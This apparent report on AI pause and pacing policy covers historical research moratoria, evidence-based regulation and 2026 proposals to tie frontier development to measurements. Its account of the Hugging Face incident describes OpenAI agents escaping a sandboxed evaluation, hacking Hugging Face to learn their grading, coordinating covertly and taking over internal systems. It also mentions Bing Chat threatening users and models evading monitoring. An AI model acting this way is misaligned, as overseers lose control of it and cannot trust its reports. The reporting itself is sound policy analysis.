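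Critics of the letter disagreed with one another too. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little, and called for an indefinite halt. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru thought the letter played up science-fiction scenarios at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

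### What happened in the six months

No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but that was the company's own schedule. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Musk announced xAI, and Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download. Google was developing Gemini, which it released in December.

Governments did more than the labs, but none limited training. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million and put Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, in charge. The European Parliament agreed its position on the EU's AI Act in June. In July, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and China issued rules for generative AI. Some of this was under way before March, and ChatGPT's success would have drawn governments' attention anyway. The letter probably added some urgency,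 but it is hard to tell how much.

### Was the letter premature?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants frontier AI development to slow down now but thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

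Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the letter premature, and they stress how much people learned because developers kept going. The letter had demanded that no one develop powerful systems without first being confident that their effects would be positive. Together, the two objections make a fairly strong case against a pause meant for studying the models.

Defenders of the letter can reply that this wasn't its only purpose. It also asked for regulators, independent audits and ways of tracking computing power, and officials could have started on those whatever the models of 2023 were like. In September 2026, Amodei was still calling on governments to make other companies admit outside evaluators. If such institutions take years to build, work on them should start before the models are dangerous. Defenders can also point out that nobody knew in March 2023 that the next three years would pass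 without a catastrophe, so the good outcome doesn't prove that continuing was wise.

The reply seems right about institutions, but it supports starting to build them more than it supports halting training. The governments that acted in those six months did so without a pause. A pause would have given them more time before strong models arrived, but perhaps not much more, because labs could have kept buying chips and caught up afterwards. In Gan's model, an early pause helps even if labs catch up, but only if faster progress is not itself more dangerous.

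Amodei runs a company that was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and is now at the front, so both of his views suit its commercial interests. They may still be correct, but his argument about weak models would be more convincing if he had said in advance what a model would have to do before slowing down became worthwhile.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Defined question? | Body able to answer it? | Date for resuming? | Control over defectors? |
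|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | No, the whole of AI | One philosopher | No halt | Not needed |
| ALPAC | Yes, whether machine translation would soon be useful | Yes, with tests | No halt | Not needed |
| Lighthill | Partly, whether AI deserved support | One outsider, for two months | No halt | Not needed |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, which experiments could go ahead and how | Partly, experts with little data | Yes, in effect the conference | Mostly, through peer pressure and grants |
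| Gain-of-function | Yes, the risks and benefits of work on three viruses | Partly, too little accident data | No, it depended on a new policy | US federal funding only |
| 2023 letter | No, confidence that AI would be safe | No such body existed | A minimum of six months, with no test for ending it | None |

Having a clearly defined question seems to have mattered most in these reassessments. ALPAC could test whether people understood machine translations, and its main conclusion has held up. Lighthill had much less time to judge whether a whole field was worthwhile, and people still argue about his answer. The question in the 2023 letter was the hardest of the three, because no test could have shown that the effects of future systems would be positive.

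A pause may not end on its planned date. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year. Grace cites a longer halt, in which the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists kept the Asilomar halt short by scheduling a meeting that had to produce rules. If they had waited for proof of safety, they might have waited for years, because the proof required the experiments they had halted.

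Pauses were easiest to enforce when few people could do the research. The signatories of the 1974 letter included several of the people best able to do the experiments, and the others who could do them depended on grants and their colleagues' goodwill. The gain-of-function pause was enforced more directly, by withholding US government funding, but it didn't cover privately or foreign-funded work. The signatories of the 2023 AI letter had no similar influence over other researchers or control over their funding, and the best-known signatory started a competing AI company.

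### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Funders could enforce the earlier decisions by withholding money. The British council only had to reject applications, and American biologists who ignored the guidelines risked their NIH grants. Companies now fund frontier AI from investment and sales. If a government review concluded that AGI was fifty years away, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably carry on much as before. A single report is therefore less likely to cause another funding collapse on the British scale. Stopping research would now take laws or agreements between companies, which are harder to arrange than a refusal to fund.

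AI companies also have far more to lose by pausing than the biologists did. A biologist who waited seven months risked seeing a rival publish first, while an AI company could lose customers worth billions of dollars a year, as well as staff. Asilomar worked partly because the people asked to stop were academics with a shared reputation to protect, and most had no product to sell yet.

AI changes much faster than its reviewers are used to. The ALPAC review took 16 months, and the programs it assessed were about as bad at the end as at the beginning. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold in 16 months, and much of the evidence in such a review would be obsolete on publication. They would grow by about half in the two months Lighthill took. A modern review would have to be either quick and narrow or ongoing.

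The Asilomar scientists could also make their experiments safer by using weakened bacteria, and their findings about those bacteria remained true. AI developers have no safeguard as dependable. OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to contain them. Tests on one model also don't show whether the next is safe, because the next is built to do more. A similar conference for AI could agree on precautions for today's models within a few days, but it would have to meet again every few months.

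## Whether preparation can wait for better evidence

A review of AI can be out of date before officials read it, so a government that waits for a settled account of how close AGI is may never act. But if it hurries, it may pass rules that don't work and are hard to repeal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. The report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments and had more than 100 expert contributors. It covers general-purpose AI, not AGI in particular, and recommends no policies.

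### Why evidence about AI arrives late

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to several causes, and waiting cures few of them.

- *Scientists don't understand the systems well enough.* Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do or put a number on its reliability, as engineers in older safety-critical industries often must. Tests also miss things. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.
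- *Companies keep information to themselves.* They know what went wrong during development, and they have internal models stronger than anything outsiders can study.
- *Caution is expensive.* A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while other people suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong.
- *Governments are slow.* Developers can change the technology faster than regulators can respond to it.

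Scientific understanding should improve with time if somebody does the research, but waiting another five years wouldn't by itself make a company publish its internal test results.

The report was soon out of date too. It covers evidence up to December 2025, when agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of about three hours, meaning that an agent could be expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already announced an update to the previous edition because one report a year couldn't keep up.

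### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about the dangers of advanced AI models, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent people from getting that evidence.

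Waiting may not produce better evidence, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. So unless the law requires records, some of the evidence that cautious legislators are waiting for may never exist. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

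Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to be suspicious when AI companies ask for more evidence. But the tobacco companies were denying strong statistical evidence, which researchers had by the mid-1960s, that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about AGI.

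Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a labelling rule does. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

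They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully enacted nine by February 2025, while Britain, Canada and the US had one each, a government AI institute. Several governments have since created transparency and incident-reporting rules, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how useful these rules are.

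The other side of the dispute is closer to this position than it appears. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticise that article for vague proposals and for omitting five of its authors' links to industry. But registering a model is hardly highly committal, and many supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, collect incident reports, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence, because the current evidence is limited.

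Both sides want policy to use evidence and to produce more of it. They still disagree about whether to restrict AI to prevent harms that are predicted but not yet observed, and better reporting can't fully settle that. Regulators also need staff who can judge what companies submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions.

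### The case for preparing early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people should start preparing now for much more than misaligned AI. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people would still deliberate at the same speed as before. If the last century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

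A natural objection is that people should work only on alignment. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, other preparations won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. For example, there is limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they identify several situations in which leaving a problem to later AI would fail:

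- *The problem comes first.* A political leader or company head could use fairly advanced AI to seize power before anybody has superintelligence to help stop them. They would then control the superintelligence too.
- *The opportunity disappears.* The US and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign.
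- *People aren't ready to use the help.* In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A government that hasn't dealt with procurement and security might be unable to consult a superhuman adviser in the month when it most needed one.

The proposed bargain between the US and China is probably the weakest of these examples. It works only while neither country is confident of winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard. The problem with civil servants is much more ordinary, but governments could fix it without a treaty or a forecast.

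MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within ten years. They argue that much of the preparation would waste few resources if it proved unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. The comparison is fair for measures that need few resources. But homeowners also consider the price of insurance, and some of the proposals, such as new rules for outer space and legal rights for digital minds, would take a lot of political attention.

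### How long laws and institutions take

The EU's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank BISI's commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 29 months after the vote. Between the vote and November 2026, the time horizons of the best public models grew from minutes to 27 hours.

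Governments can create a testing institute more quickly. Britain announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, and the resulting institute published its first model test results in May 2024, but Casper and colleagues described the institute as still building capacity in February 2025.

New rules may also not last. In 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

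In an emergency, governments can move much faster than this, but some steps are hard to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A parliament could shorten such notice periods before an emergency.

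If AGI is two years away, a law on the scale of the AI Act would come too late unless legislators had already started, but a testing institute could be working within about a year. If AGI is ten years away, there is time for both. Starting with the institute makes sense in either case, because its staff can help legislators decide what the law should require.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument against organising policy around the sudden arrival of superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but object to treating it as something like a separate species.

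The argument depends on how technologies spread. People discover a principle, build useful products from it, then adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. With electricity, this took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, society will have time to adjust between a laboratory breakthrough and its effects on the economy.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which could come from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

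Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover from it, for instance because its power grid is hard to attack and its officials can handle unfamiliar threats. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They have also written that estimating the probability of AGI risk isn't meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. A ministry that agreed with them would not base its plans on such estimates, and would look for measures that work reasonably well whatever happens.

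Their view of how technologies spread fits the economic record so far, since AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. It is less reassuring about dangers inside AI companies, because a company can give a new model to its whole staff in a day. Anthropic's research could speed up without any customer changing how they work. The condition in Narayanan's keynote also looks more important since METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found an acceleration that is movement towards a discontinuity, though not one itself.

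Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, which predicts superintelligence soon. A middle ground on policy is easier to find. Williams (2026) distinguishes claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. A sceptic can reject the dates in *AI 2027* and still agree that AI is taking over more of AI research, which is enough to justify better monitoring and stronger computer security. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect far faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, also prefer measures that seem good across many possible futures.

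### Obsolete safety work and false alarms

Safety researchers who start too early may solve problems in systems that nobody will use. Amodei argued this about the models of 2023, and in Gan's model it can shift the best time for a pause. Regulations can become obsolete in the same way. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later training and from using more computing power when a model answers, so the size of the initial training run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

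How much this matters depends on what the early work produces. A technique for making one kind of model refuse dangerous requests may well be useless for its successors. But someone who has spent three years testing now-obsolete models probably still knows how to test the next one, and a legal power to inspect laboratories doesn't depend on how the models work. Casper and colleagues also argue that a poorly chosen threshold does little damage if it only triggers registration, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as the basis for a ban.

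False alarms are another drawback of acting early. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that safety concerns have taken over public debate about AI roughly once a year since the 2023 pause letter, and argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Hype and panic about superintelligence can draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

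However, a warning can be sound even if no catastrophe follows. If experts correctly warn of a 10% risk, nothing will happen nine times out of ten. The public can't easily tell a sound warning from an exaggerated one, so repeated warnings may still damage experts' credibility. People who raise an alarm could help by stating how likely they think the harm is, by when, and what evidence would change their minds. The alarm of autumn 2026 also had a better basis than most, because it followed an actual break-in.

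### What the Hugging Face incident revealed about readiness

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to have no internet access. Hundreds of them got online and broke into Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says the agents did this to find out how the evaluation was grading them. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

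*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three groups of agents that formed one after another over three months, starting in May, and secretly coordinated their work. The last group took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Staff were largely unaware of the extent of the activity.

OpenAI wasn't ready. It didn't contain the agents, and for weeks it didn't notice the scale of what they were doing. Its disclosure was also poor. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that the company seems to have known about this for months before anyone made it public. Agents also escaped containment during a security evaluation by an outside tester, Britain's AI Security Institute.

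Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Hastings-Woodhouse examined the main ones that September and found that the thresholds for action were often vague. Anthropic hadn't yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its next danger category. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. Even a framework with clear thresholds can fail if nobody notices what the model is doing.

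OpenAI responded to the incident better than it had prepared for it. It stopped the agents and paused parts of its frontier development. It also published a technical report and gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, enough access to write a second one. This was much better than Microsoft's silence in 2023, although the outside investigation covered only the attack on Hugging Face, not the takeover inside OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The incident was less serious than that, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

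Many AI safety researchers see the incident as a failure of alignment that will get harder to fix as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between that view and the one common among cybersecurity specialists. The disagreement matters for long-term research, but both views support stronger isolation during tests, better monitoring and prompt reporting. None of these measures depends on when AGI will arrive. The incident didn't involve AGI, and officials who had postponed the measures until forecasters agreed would have been unprepared for it.

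### Sorting the measures

Each preparation measure needs its own decision, because the measures would have different effects if AGI turned out to be far off. Some would be useful anyway, some would waste money, and some would do lasting damage.

| Measure | If AGI is near | If AGI is far off | When it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire and train public model testers | They can assess dangerous models | They can check exaggerated claims and ordinary products | Near or far |
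| Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers | Officials learn of failures early | Some extra paperwork, but better evidence | Near or far |
| Repair weak software in hospitals, banks and power grids | AI-run attacks do less damage | So do attacks by people | Near or far |
| Make strong models secure enough for officials to use | Better advice in a crisis | Better everyday work | Near or far |
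| Set aside money for sudden mass unemployment | Fewer people fall into poverty | The money sits idle | Only if near |
| Hire large numbers of AI company staff at company salaries | The government gains expertise quickly | It overpays for years | Only if near |
| Put all frontier research into one government project | Could reduce racing between companies | Concentrates power and ends useful competition | Harmful if far |
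| Ban the release of models that anyone can download | Dangerous models spread less easily | Independent researchers and poorer countries lose access | Harmful if far |
| Stop training people for jobs that AI may take over | Fewer people train for nothing | Shortages of skilled workers | Harmful if far |

Some of the measures at the top are worth taking even if AI stops improving. Criminals already exploit weak software in hospitals, so repairing it would prevent harm that has nothing to do with AGI. An emergency line between AI companies and senior officials would also be fairly cheap. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. That system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

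The harmful measures are hard to reverse. If a health ministry had stopped training radiologists because Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace them by 2021, it would now have too few, and new ones take many years to train. Narayanan similarly argues that people who give up on building skills because they expect AI to replace them could lose the best years for learning to work with it.

A single government project could be dangerous even if AGI is near. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't recommend creating one, but proposes safeguards in case a government does, including a board that can refuse to let the project train new models. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that merging all the projects might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would give very few people enormous power.

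The ban on downloadable models is the hardest case, because wrongly allowing these models and wrongly banning them are both difficult to undo. Nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's computers. But a ban would shut out many of the researchers who could discover what is wrong with these models. A narrower rule would require tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before each release. It would not need a definition of AGI, but it would depend on tests that Bengio and colleagues consider unreliable.

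Governments can often prepare for an expensive measure without paying for all of it now. A parliament could pass a law on emergency income support but fund it only if unemployment rose by a stated amount. The finance ministry could sign contracts with AI specialists to join the government for a year if needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. A ministry that used this trigger would need someone outside the AI companies to measure it, because Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research rely on ratings by its own models.

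The ministry can therefore start now on measures that are cheap and generally useful, because no reassessment would change that decision, as in the earlier example of a $5 billion programme. Better evidence is most valuable for measures that would waste a lot of money or do lasting damage if AGI were far off.

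## Proposals to tie the pace of AI development to evidence

Slowing frontier research would waste a great deal if AGI were far off, so a government considering it needs to know what evidence would justify a slowdown. In 2026, people in and around the AI companies proposed several ways to tie the pace of development to measurements. They disagree about what to measure and whether to slow down before agreeing on a measure.

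### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Governments and companies might then want more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

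The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, as well as Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their personal comments differ. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing will work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the race itself to slow down. The modest request probably helped attract 1,386 signatures, but it also means that signing doesn't necessarily show support for a slowdown.

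### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. Amodei feared that in 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

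1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside assessors would work inside each frontier company with access close to an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
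3. *Global coordination.* The US and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The other parts of these proposals depend on the evaluators, because a company's promise to develop AI slowly means little if nobody outside the company can check its pace.

A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block their release or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators. The other two principles are limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier more generally.

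The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve future frontier models. Staff and evaluators would have that time to find out what the new model does before the company uses it to develop a successor. He suggests this instead of a ban on all use of AI in AI research, which would be impractical because companies have used AI for years in routine parts of that research, such as writing code to filter data.

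*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

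Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project calls the November essay a step in the right direction but wants much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If they are further away, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would need China's agreement.

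Lifland therefore wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

Lifland mentions two possible deals. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The other is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the US and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

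Limits on training computing power become weaker as training methods improve. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they would have fallen below the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. An agreement to limit computing power would have to keep lowering its limits or stop research that makes training more efficient, and that research is much harder to observe than a data center.

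In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also describe four rules that the US could impose without waiting for China:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
- *Minimum shares of computing power.* At least 70%, say, would go to customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would publish the code and results of the safety work, so they would gain little by hiding capability research in it.
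- *Only older models for AI research.* A model would have to have finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- *A ceiling on risk.* Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was. The example given is a limit of 1% existential risk per month.

A ceiling on risk comes closest to regulating what people care about, but nobody can measure a risk of 1% a month. That limit is also very high, because a company that used all of it would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues think this rule would be ideal if regulators applied it well, but they would start with simpler rules because assessments of risk are so subjective.

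The group has estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A wait of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

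These are medians from very wide ranges, and the project's model had recently failed to predict how much AI would speed up Anthropic. But the pretraining delay plausibly achieves little, because researchers can keep improving their methods and use the improvements when training starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

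### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different trigger in November. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, they do this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Then

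loss = average of −ln p

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it one in two has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also show a change in pace. Using figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. However, OpenAI measured loss on only a small amount of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the acceleration is a measurement error, but notes that Toby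 Ord is concerned it might be.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is a valuable research tool but that using it as a limit has three problems.

The first is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

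| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, a regulator deciding whether a lab may continue mostly needs to know whether its model is weak, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

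凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes Kaplan's other two objections. The first is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. The second is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

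*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such cheating. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any word containing that letter, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single "zebra" in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but it could be unclear whether other changes counted as cheating, because a developer might have honest reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens or for training a model to predict several words at once.

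A limit on loss also leaves researchers free to discover better training methods that they can't yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. This could matter soon. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing down makes faster progress possible later, but they would still welcome a limit on loss, preferably together with limits on research into training methods.

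Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan would publish loss alongside a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies in a benchmark race want high scores, but a company trying to stay under a capability limit would want its model to score low. Evaluators would therefore have to train the model themselves to bring out hidden abilities, which requires much deeper access than an ordinary test.

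### The share of computing power spent on capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make its models more capable. Because the limit applies to an input, no one has to judge how capable the models are.

The company would log every job run on its chips, including who started it and which data it used. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would check the results. In an invented example, pacing cuts the share for capability research from 66% to 20%.

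Dean and Larsen describe several ways a company could cheat. It could run capability research on chips outside the logged system, or label it as safety work. It could also train on its customers' conversations, so that computing power spent on serving customers also improved the next model. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, since much safety work also makes models more useful. They think that with stronger auditing, the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. This estimate is based on the system's design, and nobody has tried the full system.

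Even with perfect accounting, a fixed share becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company that cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its computing power will be back to the original amount of computing power for that research in about ten months. If it cuts to 5%, the share that Lifland and colleagues' minimums would leave, this takes about 22 months. Their proposal addresses this by having the government adjust the shares based on measurements of frontier capabilities.

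### Measured acceleration and Anthropic's threshold

A limit could also apply once AI speeds up AI research by some factor. Such a speedup is close to what worries people about a sudden arrival of AGI. But a company could keep its measured speedup low, for example by choosing a favorable comparison period or favorable benchmarks, or by attributing more of the acceleration to hiring. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, so a company could stay below a limit of two without lying.

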